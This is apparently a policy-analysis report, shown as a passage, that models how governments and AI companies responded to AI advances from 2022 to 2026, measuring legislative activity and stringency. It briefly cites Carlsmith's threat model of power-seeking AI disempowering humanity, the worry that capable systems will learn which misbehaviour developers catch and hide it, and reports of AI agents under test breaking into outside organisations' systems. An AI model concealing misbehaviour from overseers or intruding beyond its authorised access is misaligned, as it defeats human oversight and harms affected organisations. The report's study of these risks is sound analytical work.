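# How governments and AI developers reacted to advances in AI, 2022 to 2026, and what the record can calibrate

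## Response functions and the episodes used to estimate them

After OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI systems became far more capable over the next four years, and governments and AI companies responded by signing declarations, passing laws, setting up testing bodies and promising safeguards. They later withdrew or loosened some of these measures. Anyone who forecasts the risks of AI has to guess how governments and companies will respond in the future. That guess amounts to a response function, a rule for how much protective action follows from a given level of perceived or measured danger.

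Most of the record concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Executive orders and safety institutes also come up often. An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

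### Why a forecast needs one

The guess about society's reaction can hide inside a number. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would permanently disempower humanity. He split the question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- such systems become feasible (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
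- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%);
- some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%);
- the damage scales up to the disempowerment of nearly everyone (40%);
- that outcome counts as an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith's sensitivity tests gave values from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%. The figures are therefore useful here mainly for their structure.

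Society's reaction mainly affects the fourth and fifth steps. Carlsmith put the fourth at only 65% partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and people to correct some of what caused them. Setting both steps to 100%, as if nobody ever corrected anything, raises the product to about 20%. Halving both, as a crude stand-in for a society that grows much more careful, lowers it to about 1.3%. The 20% overstates the effect of the reaction alone, because the two steps also cover technical limits on what the systems could do. Even so, the estimate could change several-fold depending on the assumed reaction, with no change in the forecast of when such systems become feasible.

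When safety improves on a fixed schedule, the chance of survival can depend heavily on how fast technology grows. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time. In one example, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1+t)², which shrinks at the same pace however fast technology grows. If technology grows like (1+t) to the power 0.5, the hazard rate adds up over all time to 2, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e⁻², or about 14%. If the power is 1.5, the total is infinite and that chance is zero. The paper's condition is only that the power exceeds 1, and the two values used here are illustrative.

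They then let a planner choose, at every moment, how much consumption to give up for safety. As society grows richer, extra consumption is worth less and survival is worth more, so the planner at first accepts a rising hazard and later gives up consumption to reduce it. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, technology grows at 2% a year, and the planner is not yet spending anything on safety. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If the planner never started spending on safety, the same growth in technology would raise the hazard by 2% a year forever, and the chance of long-run survival would be zero.

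The planner is an idealisation that knows the hazard, acts at once, never loses an election and has no rival. The 65% also depends on the value of extra consumption falling quickly enough as consumption rises; if it falls more slowly, even the best policy fails to secure long-run survival. These results are not evidence about real governments. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the rate of technological growth which minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, partly because wealth makes a planner willing to pay for safety. Using that reasoning to guide AI policy assumes that actual governments behave somewhat like the planner.

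Carlsmith gives reasons to expect at least some of this behaviour. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying, so the crashes would not continue. Failures also cost companies money. He puts the direct cost of Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which he dates to 2017 but which happened in 2018 and 2019, at about $20 billion. Nuclear accidents helped to shrink nuclear power in countries like the United States, perhaps by more than was good for them. A frightening enough AI failure might bring recalls, new laws or even international bans.

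He also thought it overoptimistic to rely on such warnings. Developers may recognise a problem without solving it, patching the behaviour they can see and leaving its cause alone. Some actors will continue for profit or advantage even when the danger is common knowledge. He compared this to climate change. The greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem decades later. If capabilities improve very quickly, there may be no time to make corrections. From these arguments, the direction of the response is fairly clear (more alarm, more action), but its size, speed and duration remain very uncertain.

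A probability alone also doesn't show which response the forecaster assumed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a particular action would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which state what happens under one policy and under another. They add that forecasts can affect what they predict. An optimistic forecast of AI progress can attract money and talent, and can also signal urgency to regulators. A widely believed forecast of disaster may therefore prompt a response that prevents the disaster.

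### A simple form

One way to write a response function is

R(t+1) = ρR(t) + g·S(t)·P(t)

where t counts months and the symbols mean the following:

- R is the strength of the response, here on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 5 (power to block a model).
- S is the signal of danger as decision-makers perceive it.
- P is political receptiveness, meaning how willing those in power are to act on such a signal.
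- g is sensitivity, the amount of new response that a given signal produces when receptiveness is held fixed.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the existing response that persists from one month to the next.

With a persistence of ρ = 0.94, 6% of the response R fades each month. If a scare pushes R up to 4 and the signal then stops, R falls to 3.76 after one month and 3.53 after two. The half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(0.94), or about 11 months, so R is close to 2 after 11 months and close to 1 after 22.

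The value 0.94 is only an example, and small changes in ρ greatly change the half-life. It is under 7 months at ρ = 0.90, about 23 months at 0.97, and nearly six years at 0.99. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how strongly governments react to a shock but disagree on whether any of the reaction will be left when the next dangerous system arrives.

Suppose the signal persists and adds 0.12 to R every month. R climbs towards 0.12/(1 − 0.94) = 2 and levels off there, because at that point R loses as much each month as the signal adds. Doubling the monthly addition doubles the plateau to 4. A constant level of alarm therefore leads to a constant level of protection, and caution can keep rising with danger only if the signal or the receptiveness keeps rising too.

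Because S and P multiply, a strong signal has no effect if receptiveness is zero. The two can differ widely, as they did in American politics in October 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump opposed slowing down, citing the danger that China would gain an advantage. A forecaster who looked only at the poll would expect much more federal restraint than one who also considered Trump's position.

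The formula is crude. A statute keeps its full force until a legislature repeals it or officials stop enforcing it, and an executive order can end in a day, so the 6% monthly decay implied by ρ is an average over many measures that mostly fail abruptly. The formula also assumes a lag of only one month between signal and response, while a parliament may need years. It is linear, so twice the signal gives twice the new response, but the globally coordinated bans that Carlsmith imagines would come only after a failure scary enough to cross some threshold. It also omits any effect of the response on the signal, although safeguards that work may make AI look safe and so weaken support for the safeguards.

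### Three inputs that are easy to confuse

A forecaster has three candidates for S, and people arguing about AI policy often switch between them without saying so.

Measured capability is what AI systems can do on tests and in demonstrations. It can be tracked as a number, but the number can stop rising while the systems improve. For example, on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts at around 90% (Sarma et al.). Many frontier models then clustered in the high 80s. The test could largely no longer register further gains, so anyone using it as the signal would have wrongly concluded that progress had nearly ended. Even a capability jump, meaning a release that marks a clear gain on some better measure, has no effect on policy until somebody with influence notices it and finds it worrying.

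Perceived danger, meaning how much harm people believe AI could do, can change in an evening without any change in the models. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The size of the shift is weak evidence about the general public, because the survey had only 89 matched participants, all of them had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book. The results do show that perceived danger can depend heavily on the speaker and the audience.

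Perceived risk can be too high or too low. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the case of a regulator who greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe and might then delay or forbid a technology because of that error. Carlsmith worried about the opposite error. More capable systems will be better at working out which misbehaviour their developers would catch, so visible warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. In the formula, S would then fall when it should rise.

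The word "danger" also covers quite different fears. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a report for the polling firm Gallup, found that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A voter with that fear may want retraining or limits on automation but have no opinion on whether a safety institute should test models for hacking ability. More general unease has also grown. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*, a report by the local radio station WOWO.

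There is some direct evidence that perceived danger increases demand for protection. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people chose between hypothetical regulatory schemes that differed in several features. Respondents who rated AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference than others for schemes that put safety ahead of innovation. They differed less from other respondents on the mode of regulation and the level at which it should happen. Fear therefore seems to affect what people want regulation to achieve more than how they want it organised. These are stated preferences, and a legislature may ignore them.

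Public salience is how much attention the public and politicians pay to AI. A person can believe that AI is very dangerous and hardly ever think about it, and a politician has little reason to act on a belief that decides no votes. Pollsters gauge salience by comparing issues. The headline of a Pew survey by Shepard (2026), *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, lists some of the issues AI competes with. Salience can rise for reasons that have little to do with what models can do. The Los Angeles Times noted that data centres became prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, but a candidate who campaigns against a data centre is not necessarily calling for tests of frontier models.

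The forecast depends on which of the three drives policy. If policy follows capability, protection should build up fairly steadily as models improve. If it follows salience, protection should come in bursts and fade as news coverage declines. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes perceived danger to be the driver. It links the expert warnings of 2023 to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley in Britain that year, and then to the international network of safety institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024. It concludes that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is a concrete driver of state policy. The sequence fits that explanation, but it fits salience about equally well, because fear of AI and attention to it rose together after ChatGPT. Separating the two explanations requires episodes in which fear and attention did not move together.

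### The five episodes

Most of the evidence comes from five episodes since 2022. Some were capability jumps, while the last was a series of incidents, and this variety helps tell the inputs apart.

| Date | Episode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to late 2023 | ChatGPT and the 2023 wave | OpenAI's chatbot reached a mass public; public warnings of extinction and the first global AI summit followed |
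| September to December 2024 | Reasoning models | OpenAI presented o1 and then o3, models trained to work through a problem at length before answering |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | A Chinese company released a reasoning model that anyone could download |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced a model with marked hacking ability |
| From July 2026 | Agent break-ins | Companies disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations |

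The first break-ins were disclosed only about three months after Mythos Preview, which makes ρ and g hard to estimate (a problem discussed near the end of the report). With ρ at 0.94, about 83% of any response to the model would still have been in place when the break-ins were disclosed, so a measure adopted that autumn could be a response to both.

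## How the strength of a policy response is measured

A risk forecast depends partly on how strongly governments respond to AI and how quickly that response fades. Most of the available data track activity, meaning how many measures governments propose or adopt. The forecast depends more on stringency, meaning how far those measures constrain the companies that build frontier models, because a legislature can pass dozens of AI laws in a year without constraining those companies any further.

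### Bills introduced and enacted

The most detailed counts cover the US states. MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, reports in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, or about 12%. In 2024 they introduced 634 and enacted 99, or about 16%. Introductions therefore rose by 91% and enactments by 45%, so a forecaster who measured the response by introductions would estimate about twice as much growth as one who measured it by enactments.

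Other counts differ from MultiState's, even for the same year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives 131 state laws for 2024, about a third more than MultiState. The two sources are close for 2025. The 2026 edition gives 150 laws for that year, according to *AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The annual number of state laws therefore rose by 45% in 2025 on MultiState's figures but by only about 15% on Stanford's, though Stanford's two figures come from different editions. The Wilder School, a school of government at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted 470 bills introduced in 2024, compared with MultiState's 634.

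| Source | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | State bills introduced | – | 634 | 1,208 |
| VCU Wilder School | State bills introduced | 132 | 470 | – |
| MultiState | State laws enacted | – | 99 | 144 |
| Stanford HAI; Burges Salmon for 2025 | State laws enacted | 49 | 131 | 150 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each source counts as an AI bill. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* combines the interests of many clients in one list and defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include bills that set up study committees. This breadth can't fully explain the disagreement, since MultiState still found fewer laws than Stanford in both years. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves the legislatures, keeps another list. In *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, Palacios Figueroa, Bryant and colleagues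 sorted NCSL's bills into themes such as biometrics and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The themes identify what a bill is about but not what it would require anyone to do.

International counts are narrower. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains how the AI Index counts AI-related laws in the G20 group of large economies. The data come from Digital Policy Alert, a monitoring project. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", AI tools analyse the legal texts, and people check the results. The total excludes pending bills and includes each law once, however many AI provisions it contains. On this measure, the United States passed 25 national laws between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20, and South Korea passed 17. Our World in Data warns that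 the totals do not measure importance, because one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

### What the bills are about

A large share of the bills have little to do with frontier models. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, examined 1,804 bills introduced in Congress and state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Some earlier trackers had counted every bill that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Pham and colleagues searched for a longer list of terms, including "facial recognition" and "large language model", and set a minimum number or density of matches to exclude passing mentions. This removed an Arizona bill on pornography that named facial recognition only once. They also excluded about 89 budget bills and all bills from Puerto Rico's legislature,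 which are mostly in Spanish.

The filter was still fairly loose, because it kept any bill that used "artificial intelligence" even once, whatever the bill's main subject. The study's examples of health bills include a Virginia bill whose title is about keeping a licensed physician on duty in emergency departments.

The team sorted the bills with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each document comes from each group. The model produced 12 topics, which the team merged by hand into seven clusters. A bill could belong to several clusters, and 45 bills fitted none of the topics well enough to count. The two largest clusters were synthetic content and generative AI (542 bills) and task forces to study AI (531), followed by education (335), then consumer protection and system regulation (319). Health, law enforcement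 and social media had between 100 and 200 each.

None of the seven clusters is specifically about the safety of frontier models. The closest is consumer protection and system regulation, which covers audits and impact assessments for AI in high-risk areas and includes a Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems. Roughly 30% of the bills in the sample focus on task forces, which place no duties on developers. Similarly, 296 of the 888 state bills from 2019 to 2024 in the VCU Wilder School's data concerned the government's own use of AI, a category that would include procurement rules.

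Copying could also inflate the totals, since a template introduced in ten states counts as ten bills. Pham and colleagues compared their bills with three templates, from the human resources company Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council. They called a bill highly similar if its text closely matched at least ten of a template's sentences. The news site The Record had previously linked six state bills to Workday's template. The method identified five of the six, missing one from Connecticut, and found another from Oklahoma. At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample, were highly similar to any of the three templates. Copying from these templates therefore explains very little of the rise, though legislators may also copy from one another.

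Enacted laws have the same problem as bills. States passed 36 laws against AI-generated intimate imagery in 2024, according to *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report*. If Stanford's count of 131 state AI laws for that year includes all 36, they make up more than a quarter of the total. These laws may protect people well, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about how governments react when a model becomes better at hacking.

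A tally of AI laws would count a law that limits regulators the same as one that places duties on developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists both Montana's Right to Compute Act and California's SB 53 among the major policy events of 2025. Montana's act protects residents' right to own and use computing resources for lawful AI activities without undue government restriction, while SB 53 requires developers of large AI models to disclose safety protocols and incident reports.

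Narrower trackers remove some of this noise. The University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* separates bills mainly about AI from bills in which AI is a tool within another policy area. Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025) covers only enacted laws and key bills that affect the private sector, and finds that legislatures moved towards targeted rules focused on transparency. That finding is more useful to a forecaster than a total because it shows what kind of duty the states chose.

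### Mentions, witnesses and policy databases

Some indicators track how much legislatures talk about AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings keep rising across 75 countries. In the US Congress, the number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, when 37% came from industry and 15% from academia, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. These counts measure political salience, a possible cause of a policy response. Using them to measure the response too would make salience seem to explain policy almost perfectly, because the same counts would measure both.

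Policy databases cover more than statutes. Digital Policy Alert monitors the G20 countries daily and links each entry to an official government source. This makes the entries easy to verify, but they vary widely in legal force. The September 2026 *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists a joint call by 20 governments and the European Union for control of frontier models alongside an Italian decree on liability and a bill newly introduced in Australia's parliament.

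AGORA is a database from the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It holds documents from governments and private companies and labels them with 78 subject tags (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). These tags make it easy to find every document about a subject such as testing, but the same tag covers both voluntary guidance on testing and a law that requires it. OECD.AI, the policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also catalogues national strategies and policies. Stanford HAI warns that data on published national strategies show what governments intend rather than what they have carried out, and the same caution applies to any such catalogue.

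### Scoring policy texts by machine

Reading every document by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate the work. Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores a policy text on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a rubric, a weighted list of things to look for. In the safety rubric, requirements to test and evaluate AI systems carry 25% of the weight and whistleblower protections carry 10%. The five rubrics contain 31 items, which the team chose with the help of interviews with 24 experts and 91 model policies.

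The software cuts each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model then converts every passage, and every rubric item, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool compares a passage a with a rubric item b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For each item, the tool keeps only the best-matching passage in the policy, then takes a weighted average of the item scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The EU AI Act scores 58.67 on testing, which has a weight of one quarter and so adds 14.7 points to the Act's safety score. The other six items bring the total to 58.1.

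The validation results are mixed. By the team's count, 73 of the 91 model policies scored highest on the goal that the experts and researchers had assigned them to, but some agreement was to be expected because the rubrics were partly based on the same policies. Agreement was much lower for the safety policies. In the paper's table of scores, only 9 of the 20 scored highest on safety, and the others often scored higher on national security.

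The team also ran the tool on 883 US government documents from AGORA and compared its results with those of two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. All three gave broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but they differed on whether documents belonged under safety or national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of accuracy, because two systems can put the same number of documents in a category without choosing the same ones.

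The larger problem for a response function is that the tool can't detect legal force. According to the paper, the scores show whether a topic is present, but don't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. On safety, a voluntary management standard from the International Organization for Standardization scored 61.8, and a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored 59.7. Both scored higher than two binding laws, the EU AI Act (58.1) and California's SB 53 (55.3). (The main text gives the EU AI Act 61.4, but the paper's item scores and weights produce 58.1.) A voluntary guide can discuss testing at length because its purpose is to explain good practice, while a statute may create a duty in one sentence.

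SB 53 also appears twice in the results, with a safety score of 43.9 among the industrial policies and 55.3 among the safety policies. The tool may have processed different parts of the law each time. The 11-point gap between the two scores is much larger than the gap between SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

Asking language models to judge a measure's force directly might work better. The same study gave six commercial models a scoring guide in which 25 meant a weak or symbolic mention and 100 meant a central focus with enforceable mandates. This scale is closer to a measure of stringency, but the models' safety scores for SB 53 ranged from 50 to 78.75 under the same instructions. Machine coding can already help find and sort documents, but for now a person still has to read each measure to establish what it requires.

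### A scale from 0 to 5

The scale used here rates a measure by the strongest constraint it places on frontier developers:

- 0: nothing
- 1: a statement
- 2: a voluntary commitment or an advisory body
- 3: a binding duty to disclose or report
- 4: a binding duty to test, audit or secure models
- 5: power to block or halt a model

The declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley in 2023 is a 1. A law that creates a task force is a 2, because it binds the government but not developers. A law that only punishes people who make deepfakes is a 0, however severe the penalty. A company's pause of its own training is a 2, because the company can resume whenever it likes. Such a pause may still do more for safety than a disclosure law that nobody enforces, so the levels are not a ranking of how much good each measure does. A measure that removes protections has no level of its own, but it lowers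 the level of whatever it repeals or weakens.

The scale is ordinal, so the numbers give an order but the steps between them need not be equal. Two level-2 measures do not add up to a level 4, and averages can mislead. Suppose one country has measures at levels 5 and 1, and another has measures at levels 4 and 3. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second country looks stricter. Relabelling levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps their order but changes the averages to 8.5 and 6, so the first country looks stricter even though no law has changed.

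This also affects the half-life from the previous section, because a fall from 4 to 2 halves the strength only if we assume that every step is equally large. A forecaster can measure a half-life without this assumption by listing every measure that reached level 3 or above and finding how long it takes for half of them to drop below level 3.

Scope, duration and enforcement need separate entries, because a single number would hide the difference between a strict law that covers no existing model and a modest one that covers them all. Scope covers which developers and models a measure reaches, and in which territory. Duration covers when it takes effect and when it ends. Enforcement covers who can punish a breach and whether they ever have. Several experts interviewed by Carvão and colleagues warned that a statute's wording gives an incomplete picture of its effects, and one suggested adding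 an enforcement item to every rubric.

The joint call from September 2026 and California's SB 53 show how the coding works:

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 3 |
| Scope | 20 governments and the EU; no legal duties for developers | Developers of large AI models, under one state's law |
| Duration | Adopted September 2026; no legal force to expire | Signed September 2025; lasts until repeal or federal preemption |
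| Enforcement | None | Legal; penalties sought and imposed need their own record |

The call has a more forceful title and support from far more governments, but the state law constrains developers more. Titles are even less reliable for measures that have not passed. The Australian bill in the September roundup, the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill, would be a 5 once enacted if it grants the power its title suggests. Until then, its level in force is 0, and it belongs in a separate list of proposals.

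Some codings are disputable. For example, a coder could give SB 53 a 4 if they read it as also requiring developers to carry out the safety measures they describe. Two people should therefore code each measure independently and publish how often they agree, because a one-level disagreement between coders could otherwise look like a change in policy.

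## Why ChatGPT moved policy more than later, larger capability gains

ChatGPT prompted the largest wave of policy on frontier AI up to 2025, although it was a modest technical step. OpenAI built it on GPT-3.5, a family of models that software developers had been able to use since March 2022. On 30 November 2022, the company released a refined version with a chat interface that anyone could use for free. The models of 2024 and 2025 were far more capable, but governments did much less in response.

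### How large the gains were

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists these scores alongside time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

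| Model | Release | ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | – | 0.6 minutes (2023 version) | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 minutes | 9 times |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 39 minutes | 7 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.7 | 137 minutes | 3.5 times |

A later Epoch AI table lists o1 at 142.7 and GPT-4 at 126.2, the same gap as before. Its best available score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, so much of the gain came within six months.

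On the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to o1 was more than twice as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On the time horizon, the earlier step was slightly larger in proportion. The essay *General capability* explains that ECI gains are hard to compare because modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase as going from 115 to 130. The early scores are also very uncertain. Epoch's ranges for GPT-3.5 (104 to 122) and GPT-4 (115 to 133) overlap.

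It is therefore unclear whether o1 was a bigger advance than GPT-4. But capability kept rising quickly after 2023 on both measures, and ChatGPT at its launch added little to what developers could already use. These two facts alone make the policy record puzzling for anyone who expects governments to respond to measured capability.

Epoch's best estimate is that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. Policy began to retreat soon afterwards, but the dates are too uncertain to conclude that governments relaxed just as the technology accelerated. Epoch's 90% interval for the turning point runs from March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to August 2024. The evidence for the speed-up itself is stronger. When Epoch repeatedly resampled its data, a line with a bend scored better than a straight line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the statistical criterion.

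Whether ChatGPT moved policy more than later capability gains also depends on how one measures policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, 440% more than the year before, and enacted 14. Counts by MultiState and the Wilder School kept rising in 2024 and 2025, so bill counts show no drop in policy activity after the initial reaction to ChatGPT. A drop appears only in measures aimed at frontier developers. National governments and the EU agreed on several of these within about a year of ChatGPT, including a US executive order and the Bletchley declaration, but produced no comparable set in the year after o1.

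### Use by the public

ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) cites an estimate by the investment bank UBS that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022. UBS thought it had probably reached 100 million monthly users by the end of January. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram about two and a half years. These are outside estimates, and *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS relied on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Even if the estimates are too high by half, tens of millions of people had tried the system within two months, and many politicians and their staff could easily have been among them.

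The number of users can't be the whole explanation, however. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users in 2025, the year the company made GPT-5 available to all of them. Far more people therefore had access to GPT-5 in its first weeks than had used ChatGPT by January 2023, yet no similar wave of policy followed. The earlier users differed in that most had never talked to such a system before. If that first contact drove the policy response, little of the effect remained by 2025, and a forecaster should not expect a better chatbot to repeat it.

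Novelty wasn't enough to draw this much attention either. OpenAI had already let the public use DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions, and it attracted much less discussion. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest three reasons. Writing is part of more jobs than image-making, people find it harder to tell AI text from human text, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT more legitimacy and publicity. They did not test these reasons against each other. The partnership explains the first two months least well, because Microsoft didn't bring the technology to its Bing search engine until February 2023. The role of writing in so many jobs seems more plausible, because it gave office workers, teachers and legislators a personal reason to pay attention.

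### Attention without much fear

Rauchfleisch and colleagues also collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between its launch and 1 February 2023. They estimated each user's occupation and country, and classified each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT. People in jobs that rely on programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and to be positive. People whose jobs centre on writing tended to join later and to be more sceptical. The discussion became more critical over time mainly because these sceptics joined, while the early enthusiasts largely kept their views.

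This matters for S, the perceived danger in the response function, because average worry can rise without anyone changing their mind if a different group starts talking. Rauchfleisch and colleagues review other studies of Twitter, which found that the mood in the months after the launch was generally positive or neutral. Attention therefore seems to have surged before fear did, at least among Twitter users, who are unusually likely to work in technology, the media or universities.

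Press coverage could have turned that attention into concern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate while politicians were relatively quiet, and it proposes that the debate became more focused on risk in recent years. If the same happened elsewhere, ChatGPT gave researchers who were already worried a much larger audience. But the study covers one country and appeared two weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, so it can't show whether the press treated reasoning models differently. Coverage is also hard to separate from ChatGPT's popularity as a cause, because journalists had good reason to write about a product their readers were trying.

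### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best before-and-after evidence on the views of people in government comes from Hatz and colleagues. They put the same questions to 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and cities about six months before ChatGPT's launch, and to 504 about six months after it. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%.

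Samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about six points by chance, so the 18-point rise is probably real. Republicans also made up a slightly larger share of the second sample (59%, up from 55%), which should have lowered overall support. But different people answered each wave, so the survey can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Officials who became interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer the second wave.

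The officials' expectations about AI changed less than their support for regulation. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in the effects officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050 on jobs, surveillance, democracy or other specific areas. That would suggest attention to AI influenced them more than fear of it, but their expectations about AI's overall effect up to 2100 suggest the opposite. The share who expected a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected a positive one fell from 37% to 22%. This change is harder to interpret because the researchers also used that question in an experiment within the survey.

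Support for particular policies, such as a tax on robots or stronger antitrust rules, did not change significantly either. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so the survey could have missed moderate shifts. Taken at face value, the results show that officials had become more convinced that somebody should regulate AI but had not settled on how. In the pooled results, 57% thought their own local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so officials were mostly supporting action by someone else. Members of Congress or national ministers may have reacted differently.

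### Wide support but low priority

Voters had similar views, but there is little sign that they demanded the policies of 2023. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that other research finds broad support for strong regulation. But in the June 2025 survey they draw on, which covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

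Internet searches fit the same pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, after press stories linking chatbots to suicides. Search data usually show interest relative to a peak, so a large rise in 2025 could hide a small one in 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the conclusion, because they want campaigners to talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that public pressure forced governments to act after ChatGPT.

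Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine what happens on issues the public gives low priority. This describes 2023 well. ChatGPT made AI interesting to almost everyone, but officials and experts decided what to do about it. Low public priority would also explain why the policies were so easy to loosen later, since few voters were likely to punish a government for abandoning them.

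### Rules already in progress

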